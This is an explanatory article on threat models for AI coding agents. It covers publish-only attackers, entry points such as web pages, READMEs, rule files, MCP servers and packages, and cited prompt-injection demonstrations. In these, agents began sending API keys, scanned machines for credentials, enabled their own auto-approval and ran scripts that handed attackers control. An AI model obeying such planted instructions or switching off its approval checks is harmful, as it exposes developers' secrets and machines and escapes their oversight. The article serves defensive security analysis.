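# Threat Modelling for AI Coding Assistants: The Attacker, the Developer and the Workstation

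## What a threat model is, and what a coding agent can do on a developer's machine

An AI coding assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that helps people write software. The first widely used assistants completed lines of code while a developer typed, and the developer decided what to keep. Newer ones take a request in ordinary language, read and change a project's files, run commands in a terminal and look things up online. Assistants that can do all this, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, are called coding agents.

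A developer who starts such a program on a laptop gives it the permissions of their own account. The program also reads web pages, documentation and public code that strangers wrote. Whether someone who can only publish text could cause commands to run on that laptop depends heavily on what one assumes about the attacker, the developer and the machine. A threat model records those assumptions.

Coding agents are now in common use. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, reports that 90% used agents at work at least weekly in May to July 2026, and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), based on a poll of 1,100 people in late April, reports lower use. In that poll, 59% used agents at work at any frequency, compared with 31% in the site's 2025 annual survey, and only half used them at least weekly.

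The two polls measured different things. Stack Overflow asked about agents in any kind of work, "development or otherwise", and its respondents included executives and students. JetBrains counted only people in programming jobs and reweighted their answers to match the world's developers, though it also sells coding agents. Its 90% includes agents that run on a vendor's servers, so the share of developers who let an agent act on their own workstation is lower by an unknown amount. Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of respondents to Stack Overflow's much larger annual survey for 2026 use "AI coding assistants or agents", but that category includes tools that only suggest code, so the figure does not show how many use agents. A fair reading is that somewhere between half and nine-tenths of developers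 use agents weekly, and even the lower end makes the agent a normal part of the machine to be defended.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what the defender wants to protect, who attacks it, what the attacker can and cannot do, and which defences are in place. It begins with the assets, which on a developer's laptop include source code, the keys to servers and cloud accounts, and the ability to publish software under the developer's name. The attacker's goal is what they want to do with an asset, such as copying a key once or keeping control of the machine for months. Assets and goals should be listed separately because a defence that stops an attacker from copying source code may not stop them from altering it.

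Starting access is whatever the attacker has before the attack begins, such as a stolen laptop, a password, or only an account on a public website. A publish-only attacker, who can put material online but has no physical, login or administrator access to the victim's machine, is at the weak end of this range. Knowledge is separate from access, and an attacker may or may not know which agent the victim uses, which operating system it runs on, and where the valuable files are.

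A threat model also includes assumptions about the user's behaviour, and these differ sharply between published studies. *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes a fairly careful developer who avoids phishing links, knows about the risk of planted instructions, watches the agent's interface and refuses plainly destructive commands. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers have already allowed their agents to run commands without asking. The researchers chose this assumption because they considered the practice common and because it let them automate their tests. An attentive developer who reviews each command might immediately spot and stop an attack that works under this assumption.

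The threat model also includes the defences in place: approval prompts, limits on what the agent may touch, and software that monitors the machine. Finally, it must define a successful attack. In *Your AI, My Shell*, an attack fails if the agent ignores the planted instruction or refuses to run the unauthorised command. The test cases include a command that only lists the machine's environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) and one that packs the user's home folder into an archive. Both can count as successes, although their consequences for a victim are very different. The attacker in *Cuckoo Attack* wants lasting control of the workstation, a much more demanding goal. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that reached the stated goal under one experiment's conditions, so readers need to compare every part of the two papers' threat models before comparing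 their percentages.

### One installation, step by step

A developer might ask an agent to install a testing tool in a project by following the instructions on the tool's website. The job is dull, so it is natural to delegate. *Cuckoo Attack* reports a user study by Liu and colleagues in which more than half of the participants delegated this kind of configuration work. The agent does the job in a loop.

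| Step | What happens | Where outside text enters | Where the user's permissions come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer types the task; the agent adds standing instructions and project files | In any project file that came from elsewhere | Reading files |
| Retrieval | The agent fetches the installation page | Directly: whoever can edit the page chooses the words | Using the network |
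| Plan | The model works out a series of steps | Nothing new, but the page shapes the plan | Not yet |
| File edit | The agent adds the tool to the project's configuration | In lines that the agent copies from the page | Changing files |
| Command | The agent runs the installer in a terminal | As downloaded code, which now runs | Potentially everything the account may do |
| Result | The installer's messages go back to the model | In messages that the tool's author wrote | In whatever the agent does next |

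The agent repeats this loop until it marks the task as finished. If the installer fails, the error message becomes new input, and the agent may search for it, open a forum post and try the fix suggested there. The agent therefore keeps taking in outside text long after the developer has stopped typing, including text from pages the developer never chose.

The command step runs an installer, which is itself a program. It has the developer's permissions and can start further programs. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets even when the resulting code shows neither. A developer who checks every changed line may still not know what the agent did to produce it. The file edit can also have a delayed effect, because many configuration files can contain commands that run when someone builds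 the project.

Several common features supply input to this loop or restrict it. A rule file is a text file of standing instructions, such as a team's naming conventions, that the agent loads when it opens a project. Developers often copy rule files from public collections. An agent skill is a downloadable package of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular task. An MCP server is a program that gives the agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to them. For example, an MCP server for GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's open-source code, lets an agent read the problem reports that strangers file against a project.

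The most familiar restraint is the approval prompt, where the agent shows a command and waits for the developer to approve it. The auto-approval setting removes this wait. A workspace trust dialog appears earlier, when the developer opens an unfamiliar folder, so the developer can decide whether to trust its contents before the editor lets them run anything automatically.

### How a web page turns into an instruction

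An attacker might add a sentence to the installation page that asks for an extra step unrelated to the tool. If the agent carries out that step, the attacker has achieved an indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system reads instructions hidden in other material and follows them as if they came from its user. The word "indirect" distinguishes this from a user typing the manipulation into the chat.

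The weakness comes from how language models take in text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes its reply from one long sequence of them. That sequence includes the vendor's instructions, the developer's request, the rule file, the fetched page and the output of the last command. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies the root of the problem as the lack of any structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. Vendors can label the different parts and train a model to give outside text less authority, but the labels are also tokens, and the training can work in most cases and still fail in some.

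Databases once had a comparable weakness. If a website carelessly passed a visitor's typed text to its database, the database could treat part of that text as a command. The standard remedy is to send the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A typical language model lacks this separation because it receives the installation page through the same channel as its instructions.

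Even a clean separation would not solve the problem in the example, because the developer wants the agent to do what the page describes. The agent therefore cannot treat everything on the page as data, and has to judge whether each step belongs to the job. An attacker can make that judgement harder with a plausible pretext. In one demonstration for *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu and colleagues added a line to a rule file asking the agent to send the project's API keys (the passwords that programs use with online services) to an outside server, and presented this as a debugging measure. Cursor displayed a message saying it would find the keys and send them, and then began to do so.

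That paper's main experiments used mid-2025 software, including the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later models may well refuse such a crude request more often, so how often an agent complies has to be measured again for each new version. The shared token sequence is more lasting, and it explains why almost any text can carry the attack. In the Windsurf editor, a file name was enough, because the editor inserted file names into the model's input.

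A successful injection against an ordinary chatbot produces a bad answer, which the user can still reject. A coding agent can act on the injected instruction and adapt if its first attempt goes badly. In the 2026 paper's tests, an agent with a planted instruction to find cloud credentials first scanned the machine from its top-level folder, then switched to the user's home folder to search more efficiently. The attacker did not need to know where the credentials were. This matters for the knowledge entry in a threat model because a conventional malicious script often fails on a machine its writer did not foresee, whereas an agent can discover much of what the attacker does not know.

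### User permissions and administrator permissions

An operating system runs each program under an account, and the account's permissions determine what the program can do. A program running under an ordinary user account can read and change that user's files, start other programs and open network connections. It can usually also set a program to start whenever the user logs in. Changing the operating system, creating accounts, reading other people's private files and switching off protected security software normally require administrator permissions, which Linux and macOS associate with an account named root. Many systems let an authorised person use these permissions for a single task after entering a password or confirming a prompt. Windows calls the confirmation step User Account Control.

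A coding agent on a workstation usually inherits the permissions of the editor or terminal that started it, unless a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) narrows them. These are normally the developer's ordinary user permissions. Login keys, cloud credentials and source code are commonly stored in the developer's own folders, where everyday tools have to read them, so an attacker doesn't need administrator rights to steal them.

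Other goals do require administrator permissions. Liu and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that hijacked assistants created new user accounts and changed the system's authentication settings. Both actions need these permissions on a normally configured Linux machine, so whether the finding applies to a particular laptop depends on which account the agent runs under and how easily that account can gain higher rights. The *Cuckoo Attack* threat model includes an attacker who cannot get past User Account Control. This attacker cannot make some system-wide changes but can still reach the developer's own keys.

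### Intrusion detection and endpoint detection

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors a network or a machine for signs of attack and raises alerts. A network IDS inspects traffic, typically comparing it with patterns from known attacks or with a record of normal activity. It can detect that a laptop has contacted a suspicious server, but encryption often hides what the laptop sent, and the traffic alone seldom identifies the program that sent it.

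Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on the workstation. It records processes, files and connections, including which program started which, and it alerts on or blocks suspicious behaviour. A security team can typically use it to stop a program or cut the machine off from the network. An IDS can also run on a single machine, but EDR generally keeps a fuller record of what programs do there and can intervene.

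During the installation above, a network IDS might register an encrypted download from a software repository. An EDR product could record the editor starting a terminal, the terminal starting the installer, and the installer writing files and opening a connection. Neither record would usually contain the developer's request or the sentence on the web page that led to an extra command. Without those, it is hard to tell a step the developer wanted from one an attacker added. How often real products raise an alert anyway would have to be measured.

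The assumption in Liu and colleagues' *Cuckoo Attack* that the attacker "cannot bypass standard defences", such as an IDS, is therefore less restrictive than it sounds. It rules out an attacker who disables the monitoring or evades a block, but an attacker whose commands pass for ordinary development work may never have to do either. To make the assumption testable, a threat model has to specify the kind of monitoring, where it runs, whether it blocks or only alerts, and whether anyone reads the alerts in time to act.

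## How to specify an attacker who can publish online but has no access to the machine

Besides its assumption about standard defences, *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu et al.) assumes that the attacker has no physical or privileged access to the victim's system and does not know of any unpatched operating-system flaws, but can freely publish or modify online resources. Later papers on coding agents describe similar attackers. Each clause of *Cuckoo Attack*'s short, modest-sounding description leaves more unspecified than it appears to.

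### The clauses one at a time

Excluding physical and privileged access rules out a thief with the laptop, a visitor who plugs in a device, and an intruder who already has an administrator password. Read literally, it does not rule out a colleague with an ordinary login on the same machine, because that login is not privileged. The term "publish-only attacker" excludes logins of every kind. Neither wording covers access to other systems. A contractor who can commit code to the company's repository may never have touched the victim's laptop, but is still much better placed to attack it than a stranger who can only publish online.

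Under the clause about operating-system flaws, the machine may well have such flaws, but the attacker does not know about them and so cannot use them to get from a user account to administrator rights. Flaws in the editor, the agent and its extensions remain in scope, and the attack uses them. Liu and colleagues found that the Trae editor applied file edits before the developer had confirmed them, and that Zed did not show edits in the foreground by default. They reported their findings to the vendors as vulnerabilities, and Microsoft and ByteDance confirmed them. In the demonstration, the planted command ran in eight of nine combinations of agent and editor. It did not run in Cursor, and the researchers tentatively attribute this to a filter on one configuration file.

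A vendor can repair a flaw of this kind much more easily than it can separate instructions from data inside a language model, so it matters whether an attack needs one. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes how planted text could lead GitHub Copilot to edit its own settings file and turn on auto-approval, until Microsoft patched the problem in August 2025. An attacker with the same access and skill could do less after the patch. A specification should therefore state whether the attacker knows of undisclosed flaws in the agent, only published ones, or none.

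Liu and colleagues assume that their attacker cannot bypass standard defences, and give as examples an IDS and operating-system protections such as User Account Control. User Account Control stops the attacker from raising their permissions silently, but the attacker can still request them. If a developer expects an installer to need administrator rights and clicks "yes", the attacker gains those rights without bypassing the control. In effect, the paper uses "standard defences" to mean those that existed before coding agents. Its examples omit the agent's own safeguards (the approval prompt, the summary of planned work and the model's trained refusals), although much of the paper is about how planted instructions get past them.

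The attacker's only power is the freedom to publish or modify online resources, and "modify" is vague. Anyone can modify their own web page, and editing an open wiki takes an account at most. Changing the official installation page of a popular tool takes a stolen password or a job with its maker. The demonstration did not need that level of access. Liu and colleagues copied a legitimate repository for an MCP server and altered the installation instructions in their copy. They assumed that an attacker would then promote the copy through forums and blogs. They also ran a server that delivered the follow-up program. Reading "modify" to include changing other people's documentation gives the attacker a power that the demonstration never used.

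### Where the attacker writes and the agent reads

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the minimum requirement for indirect prompt injection as the ability to place content somewhere in the agent's information environment. That is correct, but "somewhere" needs pinning down for any particular attacker and any particular agent. Two sets are enough to do it. Let W be the set of places where the attacker can write, and let R be the set of places from which the agent reads during a task. The entry points are the places that belong to both sets:

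E = W ∩ R

If E is empty, the attacker's text cannot reach the model. An attacker can enlarge E by gaining write access to more places or by drawing the agent to places they already control. A defender can shrink E by limiting where the attacker can write or what the agent reads.

In the earlier example, a developer has an agent install a testing tool from its official page. If the attacker has a website and a forum account, W = {own website, own forum posts}. At the start of the task, R = {request, rule file, project files, official page}, so W and R do not overlap. Then the installer fails, and the agent opens a forum thread about the error. If the attacker has posted in that thread, the post becomes the one member of E. R depends on how the task unfolds, so nobody can list it completely in advance. A cautious defender should therefore use the largest R that the agent's settings permit,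 rather than the R of a task that goes well.

*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) uses a related notation that divides the model's input into a region D, which the developer wrote, and an untrusted region U, which holds imported files, pasted snippets, retrieved examples and the output of other tools. The assistant's answer depends on both regions, D ∪ U. The attacker's entry points are usually a small part of U, because most of the outside text that an agent reads comes from people who mean no harm. The size of U measures how much an agent relies on text of uncertain origin, and W ∩ R is the part of that text that a particular attacker controls.

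On GitHub, W ∩ R depends heavily on whose agent is reading. A project's maintainers publish its README, the page that introduces the repository, and visitors' agents read it. Anyone with an account can post issues (problem reports), pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments, and the maintainers' agents read them. Nakibly and Babo (2026) draw this contrast in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* They searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, and more than two million READMEs, for text that GitHub does not display to human readers but that an agent receives in full. They found 43 attacks in the issues, pull requests and comments, and 4 in the READMEs.

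An outsider who dislikes a well-known project can thus reach its maintainers' agents immediately, but can reach its visitors' agents through the README only if a maintainer accepts the text. The counts only partly fit this account. Forty-three attacks in 142.7 million items is about one in 3.3 million, whereas four in some two million READMEs is about one in half a million. Four cases are too few to support much, and the search of READMEs covered more ways of hiding text. Still, the figures give no reason to think that READMEs are safer per file read. An attacker who wants to reach visitors can also create a repository, which makes the attacker its maintainer.

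An attack needs an entry point in E, but two attackers with one entry point each may have very different chances of success. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same malicious text in three positions, all visible to the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack succeeded in 2.2% of trials when the text was in a static debugging file, 57.8% when it was in a log, and 97.8% when a service returned it as an error message in response to the agent's own action. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.4-mini were 8.9%, 35.6% and 93.3%. These differences are too large to ignore, although the exact figures may not carry over to other settings because the experiment covered three unwanted actions in small purpose-built applications.

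### "No access" describes only the start

The set W also grows during a successful attack. At first, the attacker can write only to public places. Once the agent runs a command that the attacker chose, that command has the permissions of the developer's account, so W grows to W ∪ F, where F is everything the account can write to. F includes rule files, editor settings and source code, all of which the agent will read again in later sessions. It may also include shared repositories that the developer can push to, through which the attacker may reach colleagues' machines.

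Liu and colleagues build their attack on this change. The agent adds one entry to a configuration file as part of a job the developer requested, and the entry runs later, when the developer restarts the editor or builds the project. By then, the author of the original web page could delete it without losing their foothold on the machine.

The specification should state what the attacker controls at each stage. A planted instruction is fixed text, and a single command does only what the attacker planned in advance. The attacker gains interactive control of the machine only if the command opens a connection back to them, as it did in the *Cuckoo Attack* demonstration. Even then, they have only the agent's permissions.

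A complete specification of this attacker gives both the access they start with and the permissions they will have if the attack works. Several papers cover the change from one to the other in a single qualifying phrase. Maloyan and Namiot assume that the attacker cannot access the local machine "beyond what the agent exposes", but an agent with a terminal may expose everything in the account. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, assume that the attacker has no administrator rights and cannot directly invoke the agent's built-in tools, including the one that runs commands. They still got all six agents they tested to run commands of their choosing, because the agent invoked the tool for them. These exclusions limit only the attacker's starting access, though a reader who skims them could easily mistake them for limits on the damage.

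### Attacker positions compared

Maloyan and Namiot arrange attackers in three levels, each with the powers of the one below. The content injector can place text in issues, pull requests and code comments, and publish documentation or web pages, but cannot get into private repositories or systems that require a login. The tool publisher can also release MCP servers, agent skills and editor extensions, and may list them on official marketplaces. The network attacker can also intercept traffic in transit and tamper with DNS, the system that translates a site's name into its network address.

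An attacker who can only publish fits the content injector or the tool publisher, but the boundary between those two is not sharp. The repository in *Cuckoo Attack* offered an MCP server, which suggests a tool publisher, but the malicious part was a passage in the installation instructions, which a content injector could have written. The levels sort attackers by what they publish, while the risk depends at least as much on what the agent does with it. Maloyan and Namiot assume that no attacker can intercept the main channel between user and agent, so the network attacker must intercept traffic elsewhere, for instance between the agent and an MCP server.

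Other papers assume attacker positions that do not fit on this ladder. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies a malicious contributor who can commit code to the victim's project. Without writing any instructions, the attacker chooses changes that leave the program's behaviour intact, such as renaming a variable, but cause the victim's assistant to suggest insecure code later. In one demonstration, renaming a single variable led GitHub Copilot to write a database query with a security hole, a problem the vendor has since addressed. A successful attack puts a vulnerability in the victim's product but runs no command on the victim's workstation, so success means something quite different from what it means in *Cuckoo Attack*.

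*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a "workspace adversary" who can write or rename files in a repository that the victim later opens. This person may be the repository's maintainer, someone who submits a pull request, or someone who has compromised one of the project's dependencies. The victim has already told the agent to trust the folder, and many of the agent's actions no longer need confirmation.

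Fu and colleagues study an attacker who controls a live component that the victim's agent contacts while working, such as a test service or the server side of an application. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, also includes malicious error messages from outside services, but its attacker must prepare them in advance. With a live component, the attacker can wait, observe what the agent sends, and repeat or change the message. This attacker may have much less write access than someone with commit rights, but controls the position where planted text worked best.

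None of these papers estimates what it would cost to obtain its attacker's position, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on what each position requires.

| Position | Write access | Knowledge | Exclusions | Cost of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher in *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu and colleagues) | Online resources, such as repositories and blogs | No unpatched operating-system flaws; victim's setup left open | Physical or privileged access; bypassing an IDS or User Account Control | Low: accounts, hosting and some promotion |
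| Content injector (Maloyan and Namiot) | Issues, pull requests, code comments, documentation, web pages | Not specified | Private repositories; the agent's system prompt; the main user–agent channel; the local machine beyond what the agent exposes | Very low: a free account |
| Tool publisher (Maloyan and Namiot) | The above, plus MCP servers, skills and extensions | Not specified | System prompt, main channel and local machine, as above | Low to moderate: a tool that people want to install |
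| Network attacker (Maloyan and Namiot) | The above, plus some traffic in transit and DNS answers | Not specified | System prompt, main channel and local machine, as above | High: a place on the network path |
| Contributor with commit rights (Štorek and colleagues) | Shared source code, without changing what it does | The victim's assistant, its prompt templates, and the code it is likely to read | Control of the victim's editor; the model's internal parameters | Nothing for an insider; high for a stranger |
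| Workspace adversary (Day and colleagues) | Files and file names in a repository that the victim opens | Not specified; one variant imitated the model's own message format | Direct changes to the system prompt; network interception | Low with one's own repository; high through a compromised package |
| Controller of a live service (Fu and colleagues) | The service's replies, during the task | Whatever the victim's agent sends to the service | The victim's model, task, tools, repository and machine; forcing the victim to make contact | Moderate to high: a role in the project or a compromised service |

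The gaps in the knowledge column are a weakness of the literature, because an attacker's knowledge can matter as much as their access. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes knowledge of the model from knowledge of the task. An attacker may have the model's full internal parameters or may only be able to send it queries. They may also know exactly what the user will ask, or may have to write text that works for any request. A publish-only attacker usually cannot see the victim's request, but the subject of a page narrows the possibilities considerably. For example, someone reading a guide to installing a particular MCP server probably wants to install that server.

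*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which the attackers were at the well-informed extreme. Participants saw the whole preceding conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Of the competition's 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding. The attacker in *Beyond the Payload* (2026) is near the other end, and can change any file in a repository but does not know the victim's local environment or how the victim will phrase the task. Success rates from these two settings measure different things, even though both involve hidden instructions and a coding agent.

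In practice, an attacker can easily learn some things about the target's setup. Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker has the same version of the agent as the victim, which for a commercial product may require only a subscription. Štorek and colleagues point out that organisations tend to standardise on a few assistants, so an insider can copy a colleague's setup and rehearse against it. About one in five of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which the attackers had evidently read in the project's public workflow files. An attacker can learn less about a private laptop, although a rule file in a public repository may well reveal which agent the laptop's owner uses.

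### The victim must still come across the material

Being able to publish online is arguably not much of a capability, because many web pages are never read and an agent may read the official documentation instead of the malicious page. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) treats getting malicious text retrieved as a central research problem. Its attacker can query the search component of an AI system from outside, but even with that access, the best earlier method did not always succeed.

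Experiments often skip the search stage, which an attacker's text must pass before the model reads it. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this stage for product search, where sellers may plant text to make a chatbot recommend their goods. Earlier tests had inserted the altered product description straight into the model's input. Yin and colleagues put it back into the searchable collection and ran the whole system. When they altered the description ranked tenth, it passed the search stage in 79.9% of cases, averaged over seven attacks and two search methods. The alteration itself caused some of the failures, because text written to manipulate a model can make a document match the query less well.

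This evidence comes from shopping rather than programming, and the loss of a fifth may understate the attacker's difficulty, because these descriptions began among the top ten results and a new page would first have to reach that position. The tests of coding tools start even later. Munir and colleagues state that they measured behaviour only after the malicious comment was already in the model's input. In the *Cuckoo Attack* demonstration, the victim gave the agent the address of the malicious repository, and everything took place on an isolated local network. These tests show what happens after a tool encounters malicious content, but they don't estimate how often it would do so.

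Day and colleagues measure part of the missing step. They split the attack success rate into reachability, the share of sessions in which the agent opens the planted file, and compliance, the share of those sessions in which it then carries out the instruction:

attack success rate = reachability × compliance

In the simplest repositories, with the text in the main README, reachability was 92.1% and compliance 47.6%, for a success rate of 44.0%. With the text in source files, the success rate was 38% two folders down, where most of the working code is, and 8.5% four folders down, largely because the agent opened the deeper files less often. The tests used one open-weight model and a request to explain the whole codebase, chosen because it makes an agent read widely. A narrower request, such as a fix to one function, would probably lead the agent to open fewer planted files. Every session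 also began with the victim already inside the repository.

A full account must therefore include the chance that the victim's agent opens the attacker's repository or page, which most experiments set to one. If, for illustration, that chance is one in a thousand and 20% of the agents that open the content carry out the instruction, the attacker can expect 20 victims among 100,000 developers who attempt the relevant task, but only 0.01 at a company with 50 such developers. So the objection is strong when the attacker has a specific target, but weak when any developer will do.

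Attackers can also improve the odds that an agent finds their content without ranking highly in search results. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) examines repository squatting, in which an attacker registers a repository name that an assistant is likely to produce by mistake. The technique worked on all six coding assistants in the study. Posting in a place that an agent already monitors is simpler still. More than half of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found targeted agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run automated builds. Such an agent may read a new issue as soon as someone files it. Many of these agents run on servers, however, and in those cases the attacker gains a foothold on a developer's workstation only if the developer's own agent also reads the issue.

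### Gatekeepers and what they screen

The opposite objection is that the attacker is too powerful, since nobody can "freely" put things where developers will trust them. Maintainers review pull requests before accepting them, marketplaces can reject extensions, and hosting sites remove malicious repositories. These controls make W smaller and some of it temporary.

Anyone can generally start a repository, write a blog post or file an issue without approval, but some marketplaces review tools and skills. In their comparison of four products, Maloyan and Namiot list a marketplace review, which they call cursory, for GitHub Copilot's extensions and none for the equivalents in Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. The comparison dates from January 2026, and vendors can change such policies quickly. The paper also gives inconsistent totals (42 attack techniques in the abstract, 31 in the introduction),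 so a defender should check each marketplace's current rules rather than rely on the table.

Human reviewers may check a contribution too late or look for the wrong thing. An agent that reviews pull requests reads the proposed text before any maintainer has accepted it, so an attacker can reach the agent through an unmerged proposal. *Beyond the Payload* assumes that someone will eventually discover the malicious change, but anyone who downloads the project before then is exposed. The attack described by Štorek and colleagues is harder for reviewers to catch, because the renamed variable is harmless as code and contains no suspicious instruction.

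Automatic screening can block many attacks, at least those of a familiar kind. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks from issues, pull requests and comments against five models, outside the live projects. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded once the researchers had stripped out HTML comments, which GitHub keeps in a page's source but never displays. This simple measure affects R rather than W, because the attacker can still post the text but the agent no longer receives it. The census counted only hidden text, so the result does not apply to instructions in plain view. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* reports successful attacks on several assistants using a README that contained no hidden or AI-directed wording and presented a malicious script as a normal part of setup.

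Both objections call for replacing "can publish or modify online resources" with a list of places. Each entry should state who must approve the text, how long it is likely to stay up, and how an agent comes to read it. For the attacker in the *Cuckoo Attack* demonstration, the entry would be a repository under their own account, where text needs no approval, stays up until someone reports it, and reaches an agent when a developer supplies the address. A stranger's pull request to a popular library would need a different entry, because a maintainer reviews the text before it can reach a far larger audience.

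## How published material reaches a coding agent

Outside material reaches a coding agent through a small number of channels. Some deliver instructions, such as text on a web page, which cause harm only if the model acts on them. Others deliver code, such as packages, which run with the developer's permissions whether or not the model would have flagged them as harmful.

Day and colleagues' formula, reachability × compliance, describes attacks that work by giving the model instructions. When the attack is code, compliance matters only if the model decides whether to install it. Compliance doesn't affect the risk when a developer installs the program by hand or an editor updates it automatically. Better training against planted instructions can therefore lower the risk from web pages without reducing the risk from a malicious editor extension. Agent skills and MCP servers carry both instructions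 and code.

The table runs roughly from the channels that require least of the victim to those that require most.

| Channel and what it carries | Who can publish | Who screens it | When the agent reads or runs it | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and documentation: instructions | Anyone | Nobody before publication | When it searches or follows a link | Usually the page's address |
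| Repository files and issues: instructions, and code in scripts | Anyone, in their own repository or a public project's issues | Maintainers review files; issues appear at once | While it explores the project or sorts issues | The commands it runs, and the files if the developer opens them |
| Rule files: instructions | Anyone who can get a file into the folder | Whoever reviews changes to the project | At the start of each session | Often nothing; sometimes a mention in the agent's closing message |
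| Packages: code | Anyone with a registry account | The registry, largely after publication | On installation or first use | A name in an install command |
| Agent skills: both | Anyone with a public repository | Nobody at some registries; automatic scans at others | When a task calls for the skill | The skill's public description |
| MCP servers: both | Anyone | Depends on the directory | Code at start-up; text with each tool description and reply | Tool names and, in many agents, a request to use them |
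| Editor extensions: code | Anyone with a publisher account | The marketplace | When the editor starts | A listing with a name and a publisher |

### Web pages and repositories

Just giving the agent a task can expose a developer to a malicious web page, because the agent writes the search query, picks from the results and reads the page. Search engines remove some sites that spread malware, but they rank the rest largely by relevance to the query, which has little to do with whether the installation steps are safe.

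A repository requires slightly more of the developer, who has to download it or point the agent at it, but it lets the attacker supply text and code together. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated this in June for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems. They asked Claude Code only to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent read the setup notes, installed the requirements and encountered an error, then ran the initialisation step recommended in the error message. That step started a script that fetched a value from outside the repository and ran it as a command. The command gave the researchers interactive control of the machine under the developer's account, while the terminal showed two lines of routine setup messages.

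The model followed a plausible instruction to fix an error, and a script then fetched the harmful command and ran it, so the model never had to agree to anything that looked harmful. Hall and Engelbrecht claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack, because the harmful command is not in the repository. A scanner could in principle catch it, since the script that fetches and runs outside text is in the repository, but they may be close to right in practice. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a scanner on agent skills that downloaded and ran outside scripts, and the scanner caught 8 of 29. Even a reviewer who spots the script cannot know which command will arrive, because the attacker can change it at any time without touching the repository.

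Hall and Engelbrecht's attack was a demonstration with no victim. They report one successful chain but not the number of attempts or the agent's approval settings, so their work shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes another demonstration, in which the developer was trying to be careful. The researchers added files to a copy of a popular open-source library, including a README note that recommended a script as a routine check. They then asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security, and the agents ran the script. Both agents were in modes where a classifier approves commands it classes as safe. The same files worked unchanged on four models from two vendors.

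The developer received no warning because Claude Code's warning depends on the type of file. According to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026), earlier attacks mostly used settings files, which trigger a prompt asking whether the user trusts the folder. A README triggers no such prompt, although a sentence in one can lead to the same result as an entry in a settings file.

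### Rule files

An agent automatically loads rule files, which some vendors call memory files, so an attacker who can alter one doesn't have to rely on the agent finding it. The attacker can do this through a pull request that a maintainer accepts or a template that developers copy.

Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, examined what the developer learns about a rule file that presents the removal of safety checks as good engineering. They gave three agent set-ups 36 programming tasks in C and C++, with and without the file. Claude Code named the file in about two-thirds of its closing messages. OpenCode, which they ran with two other models, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never open. In 18 sessions the reasoning described the file as an attack, but the closing message named it in only four of those.

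The share of secure solutions changed only slightly, by between −8 and +6 percentage points, in no consistent direction. With one attempt per task, the researchers could not tell these shifts from chance. The file clearly reached the models, but the results do not show that it made their code less secure. The experiment also did not test whether a rule file can make an agent run commands.

In October 2026, Forever Security, which monitors AI agents for its customers, stopped a real attack in which a customer's coding agent tried to install a malicious package. The command to install it came from a rule file in the customer's Downloads folder. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the file was aimed at OpenAI's Codex and was disguised as a set of engineering guidelines. The package, function-color, was part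 of a campaign on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, that had gone unnoticed for about two years.

Nobody knows how the file got into the Downloads folder. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a browser saved it from a website, probably one that attackers had compromised. This is plausible because a web page can save a file to that folder without a click, and operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program but not before an agent reads a text file. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site Bleeping Computer tried a demonstration page and received a harmless file this way. If the researchers are right, the attacker needed write access to a web page but no access to the victim's machine.

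The victim must also start an agent in the Downloads folder. Codex follows a rule file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. According to Clubic, half of Forever Security's customers start agents in Downloads at least sometimes, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. The count of starts is weak evidence of frequency without the total number of sessions, and companies that buy agent monitoring may well use agents more than most companies do.

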